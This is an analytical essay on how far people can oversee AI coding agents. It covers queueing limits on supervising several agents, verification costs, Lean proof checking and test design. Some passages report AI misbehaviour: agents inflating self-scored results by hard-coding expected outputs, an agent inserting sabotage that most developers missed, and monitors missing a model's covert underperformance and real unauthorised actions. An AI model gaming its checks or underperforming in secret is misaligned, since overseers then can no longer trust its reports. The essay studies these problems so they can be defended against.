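People have adapted to similar tools before. Programmers wrote machine code by hand until compilers, which translate languages such as FORTRAN (1957), began to generate it automatically. Checking every generated instruction then became less practical. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes how computer scientists instead checked the compilers, using mathematical proofs and standard sets of tests. Most programmers today never read machine code, and few people think they should.

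The comparison is a good reason not to treat every lost skill as a loss of oversight. But a compiler starts from a program with an exact meaning, so a tester can determine whether the translation is right. A request to an agent is usually incomplete, like the one that left out the rounding rule, so somebody has to know what is missing.

The earlier adaptation to compilers also took a long time. Proofs about compilers appeared about ten years after FORTRAN, and fully verified compilers took about fifty years. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* similarly says that calculators took a generation to weaken people's mental arithmetic, while AI is changing expert work within months.

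In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) asked 331 developers at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. In their answers, 36.9% described work that had previously been beyond their reach, and developers reported learning new skills with AI. The question was about gains, so the answers can't show what developers lost.

This kind of work is also hard for the developer to check. For example, one JetBrains employee "fixed a bug in [system] despite having no prior knowledge of that codebase".

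Deliberate practice is one way to keep the skill. The *Oversight paradox* article recommends that professionals regularly work without AI, as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. In the invented example, doing every tenth task by hand would give up 73 of every 730 minutes saved. That seems a small loss for work where a missed error has serious consequences, though nobody has yet shown how much practice is enough.

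### When somebody else does the checking

So far, the person who saves the time has also done the checking. Suppose the shop hires a second developer, and the first passes the agent's change to this colleague without reading it. The first developer now saves 98 minutes instead of 73. But if the colleague, who never saw the request, needs 40 minutes to check the change, the shop saves only 58 minutes, 15 fewer than when the first developer did the checking.

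In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford researchers surveyed 1,150 American desk workers about poor AI-generated work from colleagues, which BetterUp calls "workslop". Fortune (2025) reports that 40% had encountered some in the past month. Recipients said each case took them an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes to deal with, about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the job properly. On those figures, the organisation would have saved time in these cases if the sender had not used AI, however quickly the sender produced the work.

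BetterUp estimates the cost at $186 a month per employee and over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% who receive such work, since applying it to all 10,000 would give about $22 million a year. Both figures also depend on recipients' memory and their guesses about how a document was made.

At JetBrains, 55% of the 299 employees who answered said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely to have done so (73%, compared with 50% of others), but they reported no greater benefit from AI.

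Maintainers of open-source software publish a program's code and decide which changes to accept, often as volunteers. They have less control than a manager, who can at least tell staff to check their work before sending it, because almost anyone can send maintainers a change or report a fault.

The maintainers of cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, used to pay people who reported security flaws. They ended the scheme in January 2026 after a surge of poor AI-generated reports took up much of their attention and revealed few real problems, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026).

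Such a scheme can break down when reports take much less time to produce than to check. Suppose an agent lets somebody produce a plausible report in five minutes, a maintainer needs an hour to assess it, and one report in 20 is right. For each real flaw, senders then spend 100 minutes and maintainers spend 20 hours. If the reward is worth 100 minutes of work, people will keep sending reports, however much of the maintainers' time they waste.

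Giving maintainers an AI reviewer may not solve this. GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code, introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025. Xu and colleagues found that in projects that adopted it, submissions rose sharply at first, and so did maintainers' review work. People later submitted less than before, but automated accounts continued to submit more. Maintainers dealt with human submissions faster than before and with automated ones more slowly.

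Most of those automated accounts followed fixed rules, such as updating a component when a new version appears. Accounts run by AI agents made only 1.7% of the submissions, so the study doesn't measure the effect of a large volume of agents' work. It does suggest that people submit more when review becomes quicker and more predictable, and a person still has to make the final decision on each submission.

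Maintainers can shift some of the work back to the sender by asking for evidence that is quick to check, such as a short program that triggers a reported security flaw. The maintainer can run the program in a sandbox within a minute or two, and a sender whose agent invented the flaw won't be able to supply one that works.

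## Supervising many agents at once, and why one person's attention runs out

Unlike a maintainer, who can't control how many agents strangers use, a developer can decide how many to start. Another agent adds output only if the developer can still answer its questions and check its results. About two decades ago, researchers studying how people supervise robots worked out a limit on how many robots one person can handle, and most of their reasoning also applies to software agents.

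### The limit from research on robots

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a simple robot that drives in the direction its user has chosen until it meets a tree or a rock, then waits. Neglect time (NT) is how long the user can leave the robot alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the user needs to get it working properly again. Each robot takes IT minutes of attention out of every NT + IT minutes, so the most that one person can keep working is:

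number of robots = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a coding agent can work for 20 minutes before it needs the developer, who then spends 5 minutes checking the result and giving the next instruction. While that agent works, the developer has time for four others at 5 minutes each, so the limit is five agents. If the developer also needs 3 minutes to recall what each agent was doing, the interaction time rises to 8 minutes per agent, and the limit falls to 20/8 + 1 = 3.5, or three whole agents.

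Olsen and Goodrich thought that regaining an understanding of a robot's situation was probably the largest constraint, however capable the robots became. They divided interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and instructing it. Choosing and understanding take longer as the number of robots grows, while planning takes about as long with ten robots as with two. Using an interaction time (IT) measured with one agent in the formula therefore overestimates how many agents a person can supervise.

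A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement either. A robot that drives more slowly can go longer without attention, but it gets no more done. Olsen and Goodrich also imagined a robot that worked alone for a long time but needed instructions in formal logic, and writing them could take more time than the robot saved. One person can supervise at most four agents that each run for two hours after 40 minutes of briefing and checking, compared with five that each need 5 minutes of attention after every 20 minutes of work.

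*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) applied neglect tolerance to the free time a robot leaves its user, who can spend it on more robots or on other work. The number of robots one person can supervise depends heavily on the task. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* described how to measure this number. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reported that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task, but found no such plateau in some of its own tasks.

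### When nobody notices that an agent is waiting

The formula assumes the supervisor attends to each robot the moment it needs help. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) tested what happens when people don't respond that quickly. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. The drones flew their planned routes on their own, but the operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened.

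Operators took an average of 82 seconds to deal with a drone's problem. Drones waited another 35 seconds while the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed they needed attention. When Cummings and Mitchell added these waits to interaction time (IT) in the formula, the predicted limit on drones per operator fell by 36–67%, depending on the display. It fell least with the most automated display, which armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

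One display highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. This made matters worse, because operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are uncertain, but the finding that unnoticed problems caused most of the delay is based on all 12 people.

A waiting drone may fly into danger, but a coding agent that stops to ask a question usually just loses time. Adding waiting time to IT is therefore too pessimistic for an agent that stops safely. It is about right for an agent that carries on with a guess, because any mistake grows until somebody looks.

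### Why waiting grows before the supervisor is fully busy

Even a supervisor who notices everything will keep some agents waiting, because more than one agent can need attention at the same time. Two may finish in the same minute and then none may need anything for a quarter of an hour, but the supervisor can't save that idle time for the next busy period.

The table's figures come from a standard queueing calculation, originally for one repairer who looks after several machines. Here, the agents work for 20 minutes and then need 5 minutes of the supervisor's attention on average, and both times vary randomly.

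| Agents | Share of time the developer is busy | Average wait for attention | Results handled per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | None | 2.4 |
| 3 | 55% | 2.3 minutes | 6.6 |
| 4 | 69% | 4.0 minutes | 8.3 |
| 5 | 80% | 6.2 minutes | 9.6 |
| 8 | 97% | 16.3 minutes | 11.6 |

With perfect timing, five agents would keep the developer fully busy and produce 12 results an hour. With irregular timing, they produce 9.6. Going from five agents to eight increases output by only 21% and more than doubles each agent's wait. If the developer also needs 3 minutes to recall the context each time, five agents produce only 7 results an hour and wait 15 minutes on average.

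Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the developer should supervise no more than four agents.

A team that reviews work from a whole company can have much longer queues. The developer's agents stop producing work while they wait, which limits the queue, but a company's other staff go on sending work however long the queue gets. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a classic formula for this case:

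average wait = busy / (1 − busy) × variability × average time per task

"Busy" means the share of the team's capacity in use. The first factor is 1 when the team is 50% busy, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. It grows sharply because only spare capacity can clear a backlog. A reviewer who is 50% busy has 30 spare minutes an hour, so an unexpected half-hour of work takes an hour to clear. At 90%, the reviewer has six spare minutes an hour and the same work takes five hours.

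Because of the variability factor, AI can save time on the average task and still lengthen the queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, the reviewer spends 30 minutes on each draft, but 15% of tasks come back later with an error that takes much longer to repair. The average falls to 51 minutes. Yet if one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without, because the occasional long repair delays every task behind it. If nine tasks arrive every ten hours, the average wait is about 3 hours with AI and 5 without, because any time saved per task greatly shortens the wait when a team is nearly overloaded.

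Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a reviewer who wants to minimise total costs should let more drafts through unread as the queue grows, because checking one draft delays all the others. In one simulation, the reviewer at first skipped drafts with less than an 11% chance of an error. When risky drafts became more common, the queue grew and the reviewer skipped anything below 33%. The result describes an ideal reviewer with invented costs, but it fits what happened at the software company where people reviewed a smaller share of changes as each reviewer's load grew. The company's records don't show why reviewers skipped the changes they did.

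### Choosing which question to answer

The order in which a person answers agents also affects the delay. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that stop at the same moment. One has to report daily sales and needs to know which time zone to use. The other is working on a checkout and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Either agent could instead search old records for its answer, which would spare the person but take time and might fail.

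In their mathematical model, it can be better for an agent to ask early if it has other work to do, because it can keep working while the question waits. They also prove that no rule that scores each agent separately always gives the best order, because the best question to answer first depends on what else is waiting. Their method instead compares agents in pairs. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, it reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18–31% compared with three common rules. The model assumes every answer is correct, so it accounts for the time people spend answering but not for whether they answer well when hurried.

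### How many agents people run

Most people still run one agent at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in the week before 11 June 2026. About 64% of users with personal accounts and 67% of those with company accounts never ran two agents at once. Most of the others ran no more than two at once.

By contrast, only 10.7% of OpenAI's own employees who used Codex kept to one agent, and 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point in the week. The median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours a day, while those of the top 1% ran for about 71 hours, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. These employees use the tools for free and know them unusually well, so they may show where other firms are heading. But agents counted as running at once if they overlapped for as little as 30 seconds,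 and nobody measured how well the employees checked the results.

Developers who choose to work this way report numbers close to the calculated limits. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel agents at a Microsoft research organisation. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and their maximums ranged from three to eight. One also described a cloud service that let them hand out small, separate jobs across 20 sessions.

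All 14 developers said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort. Ten arranged their windows so that they could see every agent at once, while the other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. With either arrangement, developers could miss an agent that was waiting for an answer, much as the drone operators had missed waiting drones. One developer couldn't remember what they had told the agent in another window. Another found that when two agents worked on overlapping code, reconciling their changes took longer than doing the jobs one after the other.

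The survey of American workers by Bedard and colleagues points to a similar number. Reported productivity rose as people went from one AI tool to two, rose less with a third, and dipped beyond three. Tools aren't the same as agents, and the respondents judged their own productivity, so the agreement on three may be partly coincidence.

### Why longer runs do not settle the matter

Agents can now work alone for hours, but an agent usually produces more in eight hours than anyone can check in 5 minutes. One person therefore usually can't supervise the 97 agents that the formula gives for a neglect time of eight hours and an interaction time of 5 minutes.

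If a 20-minute run takes 5 minutes to check, one developer can supervise at most five agents. The limit is the same for an eight-hour run that takes two hours to check. Longer runs do save some time, because the developer has to remember what the agent was doing only once per run. If that takes 3 minutes, the limit is 480/123 + 1 = 4.9 agents for the eight-hour runs, compared with 3.5 for the 20-minute runs. A developer can supervise many more than five agents only if checking takes a smaller share of the run.

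Many firms avoid the problem by keeping runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use across 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

Errors also get rarer as agents improve, and people look less carefully for something they seldom find. Long and colleagues cite a study in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Minimal review accounted for 67% of the failures, and trust built up through routine use for 11%. Rarity therefore seems to matter, but less than a lack of review.

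Any one task is still safer when agents make fewer errors. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 10% of tasks and the reviewer finds half, so five errors get through per 100 tasks. A better agent errs in 1% of tasks and the reviewer, now less alert, finds only a fifth, so fewer than one error gets through per 100 tasks. The total number of missed errors rises only if people respond by delegating more. If a firm delegates ten times as many tasks, eight errors get through where five did before, and each may do more damage if the firm has also begun to trust agents with more important work.

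Within a long run, one error often leads to another. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to read a file in the wrong place and later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen that step in the code. The paper analyzes 163 recorded coding sessions and 950 runs of a separate benchmark. In both, a model that took account of recent errors predicted new ones better than a model that didn't.

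These tests are exploratory, and the error labels in the coding sessions are provisional. Still, the result suggests a simple rule for someone watching several agents, which is to look first at the one that has just made a mistake. The rule fails if nobody notices the first mistake, and in an eight-hour run the agent may have built most of its work on that mistake by the time anyone looks.

More checking time doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the expertise to judge the work. The formula counts only minutes, so it would give a developer who can't judge Go code the same limit as an expert who reads at the same speed.

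### Catalini's model of cheap work and costly checking

If attention limits one developer, it may also limit a whole economy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this limit by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. In the model, automation gets cheaper quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification falls more slowly or not at all, because it depends on human time, experience, and how long it takes to find out whether something worked.

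The invented job from the last section shows why the second cost comes to dominate. With an agent, the job still took 47 minutes of briefing, checking and expected repair, so even if the agent became free and instant, one person could complete only about ten such jobs in an eight-hour day. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap". The size of this gap determines the verifiable share, the part of agents' work that people can check at a reasonable cost.

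The two costs divide work into four zones. The names in the table are theirs, and the examples are illustrations.

| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: the tax on an invoice | Runaway Risk Zone: a report based on 500 documents that nobody in the firm has read |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: fitting a kitchen | Pure Tacit Zone: deciding whether to trust a new business partner |

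In the Runaway Risk Zone, a firm that uses unchecked work gets the savings immediately, while customers or the public may bear much of the harm later. Competition pushes other firms to do the same. Catalini and colleagues warn that the result could be a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars but much of it isn't what anyone wanted.

They also argue that the supply of reviewers will shrink. People learn to judge work by first doing the routine parts of it, so a firm that gives those parts to agents stops training its future reviewers. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They describe a second problem, the "Codifier's Curse", in which experienced staff turn what they know into data that trains their replacements.

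### What the model assumes

The central conclusion follows quite directly from the assumptions. If the cost of doing work falls quickly and the cost of checking it hardly falls, the gap between them must widen and checking must become the bottleneck. The model makes this precise and shows what firms would then have reason to do. It assumes that checking costs will stay high, so it can't establish that they will. The paper acknowledges that the outcome depends on this assumption, and argues that investment in verification could prevent the harm.

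The assumption is doubtful wherever a computer can do the checking. As computing power gets cheaper, so do both running an agent and checking its proofs with a program such as Lean. In other work, the time a person needs for checking may limit the pace for years. Nobody has measured what share of agents' work is of each kind.

Some early evidence suggests that junior posts are disappearing. *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports research that found employment fell by around 16% among younger workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. This doesn't show a shortage of competent reviewers, which would appear only years later. Firms could also train people in other ways. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect practice with AI simulations to help people learn faster, which would offset some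 of the loss.

The Codifier's Curse also has a benefit for oversight. When the accountant writes the rounding rule into a test, the shop needs the accountant less, but anyone can now check the rounding in seconds. The test moves rounding from the table's hard-to-check column to its easy-to-check column.

### How overseeing may weaken the overseer

Catalini and colleagues focus mainly on how many skilled reviewers there will be. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents also makes each reviewer worse at it: "Oversight degrades the overseer." A person who approves an agent's steps all day has fewer chances to look for evidence, consider alternatives or do the task unaided, and so loses the habits needed to judge those steps well.

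They add that the damage could spread to the agents. Companies train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve or object. A tired user approves a plan because it reads well. If the company counts that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next user even less likely to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval is easier to measure than correctness.

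Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop, and the evidence for its links is uneven.

| Link | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| People approve less carefully as a session goes on | Testers stopped a smaller share of planted commands late in a session than early on |
| Long use of agents erodes existing skill | Only that people learn less about work they delegate |
| People prefer output that is easy to accept | Users of chatbots prefer and trust models that validate them too readily |
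| Companies use approval as a signal | They commonly train on human ratings, but the weight of approvals given during agents' runs is unclear |
| Weak approvals produce agents that are harder to oversee | Nothing directly |

The last link would turn a human weakness into a growing problem. A company could test it by planting the same errors in the work of successive models. If approval rates rose from one model to the next while users caught fewer of the planted errors, the loop would probably be real.

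Mitchell and colleagues also note that companies increasingly train models on feedback from other models, which they see as a further loss because it leaves people less able to correct a model through their ratings. But it should also weaken the loop they describe, since a tired user's approvals then have less effect on the model. Their practical advice includes breaks, rotation, and regular work without AI, which would help even if only the first link in the table held.

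### Checking is often easier than doing

One reason to doubt that oversight must fail is that judging a result usually takes less effort than producing it. Checking a completed sudoku is faster than solving it. The developer can place a three-item order and see whether the tax comes to 59 cents without knowing how to write the code. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first AI products to spread widely produced output people could judge in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code.

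The argument holds when the reviewer knows what a right answer looks like and a short test would reveal a wrong one, but it is much weaker when the reviewer has to read everything. Long and colleagues cite estimates that an agent writes 140–200 lines of code a minute, while a person reading with concentration manages 20–40. The reviewer has to keep up with the agent, even though reading may be easier than writing for the same person. On those figures, one agent writing without a pause would occupy at least three readers.

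It also fails when the only way to check is to repeat the work. To find out whether a literature search missed an important article, somebody has to search again.

### Tools can shorten the work

Better tools can cut the time people spend finding out which agent needs attention and what it was doing. Long and colleagues built a tool that plans which jobs can run side by side, records each session, and shows on one screen which agents are working, waiting or finished. Sixteen developers tried short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed jobs at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent on average at their busiest moment. They also reported switching between windows less, and 14 of them preferred the tool to their usual setup.

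But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. This fits Olsen and Goodrich's division of the work. The tool helped people choose an agent and understand its situation, but they still had to judge the code. In the earlier example, a tool that removed the 3 minutes of recall would raise the limit from three agents to five. Raising it to six would require a tool that shortened the 5 minutes of checking.

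Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools are necessary but object that explanations require attention, which declines with long use. That is a reason to prefer tools whose output needs little interpretation, such as a failing test, over tools that give the user more to read.

### More reliable agents need less checking

If an agent seldom makes a serious mistake, checking all its work can take more time than it saves. In the invented job, checking a task took 25 minutes and caught half of the serious errors, and each undetected error lost the firm 1,460 minutes. Checking therefore saves time over accepting the work unread only if the agent makes a serious error in more than 3.4% of tasks. But if an undetected error could lose the firm 50,000 minutes, perhaps because it affects every customer, checking saves time at any error rate above 0.1%.

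Two systems with nearly the same average accuracy can need different amounts of human checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. The second system's errors were probably easier to pick out before review, so reviewers wasted less time on good work.

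A more reliable agent can also relieve an overloaded team. Bartolucci and Vivo derive the condition that review plus expected rework must take less time than doing the task by hand. In their example, a task takes an hour by hand and 51 minutes with AI. If 11 such tasks arrive for every ten hours the team has available, the team can't keep up by hand, but it can if agents handle at least 61% of the tasks. If review and rework took more than an hour per task, adding agents would make the backlog grow faster.

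A person can supervise more agents when the agents are more reliable, provided that errors do little harm and somebody knows how often they occur. The second condition is easy to overlook, because a firm that has stopped checking its agents' work can't tell whether the error rate has changed.

### Most actions are reversible

Much of what agents do is easy to undo. A user can reverse an edit to a file, and a firm can restore last week's version of its website. If mistakes are easy to reverse, people don't need to catch them all beforehand, and one person can let many agents run.

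This argument is strong for drafts, prototypes and changes that stay inside a project, but it doesn't apply to the deleted backup or the email already sent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists this as a separate kind of failure, in which restoring the system doesn't undo the consequences outside it. The shop can correct its tax code in a minute, but that won't fix the invoices customers have already entered in their accounts.

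Somebody also has to discover the mistake before they can reverse it, and a defect with no obvious symptoms may go unnoticed for months. The shop could hold each new invoice as a draft for a day before sending it, which would make errors easy to undo during that day if somebody checked the drafts.

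## Letting tests, proofs and other AI systems do the checking

A program could check the shop's draft invoices overnight if someone had specified how to calculate the tax. Machine checking looks like the best way around the limits on human attention, because computers don't tire and keep getting cheaper. But anyone who stops reading the work has to trust whatever checks it instead.

| Method | What it establishes | What a person still has to trust |
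|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The result holds in every case the statement covers | That the statement means what people intended, and that the proof checker works |
| Test suite | The program gives the expected answers in the cases tested | That those answers are right, and that the cases would expose a fault |
| AI reviewer | Another model found certain faults, or none | The model's judgement, and its independence from the author |

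Each method in the table requires people to take more on trust than the one above it, but also handles a wider range of work. Hardly any office work has a formal proof, while an AI reviewer can comment on any document.

### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics is the clearest case of checking that keeps up with the work. In Lean, an author writes a theorem's statement and proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone who understands the statement and trusts the kernel can accept the theorem without reading the proof.

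Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof he had produced with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at 40 lines a minute, a good speed for ordinary code, would take about 7,000 hours. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, certified the proof the next day.

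The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

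In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib used in the proof matched the official one byte for byte. An altered definition could have changed the theorem's meaning. One independent checker went through the entire proof in under 28 minutes. By contrast, mathematicians needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

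Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks, but that matters little because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat them. When the mathematician who writes the Xena blog tried to compile Claude's 13-million-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores.

### The part a person still has to read

A computer can't check whether a Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty or so lines that a person has to read. Some of them state related results in Alpöge's own wording, not Mathlib's. Two of these would become false if a "less than" were changed to "less than or equal".

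A false statement can't have a valid proof, so any attempt to prove it will fail. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles, but it is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can be proved. If the two-line version had covered only fourth powers, a case mathematicians settled centuries ago, the code would compile with a valid proof of much less than the full theorem.

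An expert can usually read a theorem's statement quickly, but some statements depend on many new definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. The amount of human checking therefore depends on how many new definitions a theorem's statement needs, not on the length of its proof.

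### What "checked in Lean" can leave out

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, and about 45% of them came with Lean code. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had Lean code. A complete Lean version would almost certainly have exposed the error, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step.

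Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counted around 38 for which the code didn't even state the paper's main result. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said the code covered every main theorem.

A complete Lean proof can also differ from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) note that an AI translating a written proof succeeds once Lean accepts the result, even if the AI changed the argument to get it accepted. They report such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They also prove that no program can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text.

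Despite that theorem, an expert can still compare one statement with its translation. If the Lean statement is right, the result is true whichever argument the code uses. A mismatch between the written proof and the code matters more to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written proof, because the computer may never have checked that step.

### When the proof checker is wrong

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about a simple sequence of numbers that mathematicians had failed to settle for nearly a century. The disproof was wrong, but the proof checker Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker.

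*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes an exploit of two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to inspect one kind of expression. A second checker, nanoda, did inspect that kind, but a different bug let the particular expression used in the exploit through. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design.

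Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. He knows of no case in which one caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. De Moura, who created Lean, still recommends them, because the false proof in Lean needed a bug in both the kernel and nanoda, a second checker, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. Paulson may know of no such case partly because there were few such bugs to catch. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found very few until AI models became good at finding them.

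Some people worried that an agent would exploit a bug in Lean when it couldn't find a real proof. Breitner hasn't seen an agent do this without being asked, but he supervised Claude as it built con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that its method can't accept a false theorem. Lean's kernel checked that proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent.

The software that runs con-leche could still contain a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a second version, con-ron, written in another programming language so that the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. Misreading a theorem's statement is now probably a greater risk than a faulty checker, at least for theorems that several current checkers have accepted.

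### Proofs about software

Formal proof can also cover ordinary programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether any make it crash.

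A ten-byte input has about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible values, so even a computer that tested a billion a second would need 38 million years to try them all. Claude turned the fuzz tests into general statements, then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could crash the programs. The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

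According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 ways into the libraries' code, running on a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. A library that misreads a date without crashing could still pass.

The web shop's tax code could have the same kind of proof and still charge 60 cents of tax on three €0.99 items. To rule that out, somebody has to write a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. Here it could be one sentence saying that the tax on an invoice is the rate times the total price, rounded to the nearest cent. The accountant can check it without reading any code, and a proof that the code meets it would cover every possible order.

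If the accountant approved the wrong rule, the proof would guarantee the wrong tax. A correct rule can also be incomplete. The rule above doesn't cover refunds, so the shop could still pay back €3.57 on an order that cost €3.56. Somebody has to think of refunds and add a second rule, for example that customers never get back more than they paid.

### Tests and the cases they miss

Most software has tests instead of proofs. Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. A test that orders one €0.99 item could run every line of a shop's tax calculation, giving 100% coverage, and still pass even though the calculation rounds incorrectly.

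The developer could do better by having a program generate random orders and compare the shop's tax with the accountant's rule. At a 20% tax rate, if prices are equally likely to end in any digit, the two ways of rounding give different totals for 32% of orders with three items. The chance that none of 20 such orders reveals the fault is 0.68²⁰, or about 1 in 2,200. The computer can place the orders in seconds, but a person has to supply the rule and realise that the orders need several items.

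Another way to judge tests is to break the program on purpose, which programmers call mutation testing. If the developer changes the rounding and every test still passes, none of the tests checks the rounding. This is useful when an agent has written hundreds of tests that nobody wants to read, although it can't reveal a requirement that both the code and the tests leave out.

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which agents had to improve scientific machine-learning models. When the agents could score their own work, they inflated the results, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data or writing the expected outputs into the program. The researchers therefore had a separate agent score each model on data kept back for scoring. The shop's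 developer could similarly keep a few of the accountant's worked invoices where the coding agent can't read them.

### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer can look for faults that nobody has written a test for, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the data. In Litvak's experiment, the AI systems together found most of the errors planted in psychology papers. Luthra and colleagues cite a study with 45 expert scientists in which AI reviewers found problems that individual human reviewers had missed, though the AI reviewers still benefited from human oversight.

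Planted errors may be easier to recognise than real ones. Claude Code's action classifier missed a larger share of real unauthorised actions than of planted dangerous commands. More worryingly, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors mostly missed covert underperformance by one of its models.

False alarms determine how much human time an AI reviewer saves. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 code changes contain a serious defect, and the AI flags 90% of the defective changes and 10% of the sound ones.

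| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective changes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
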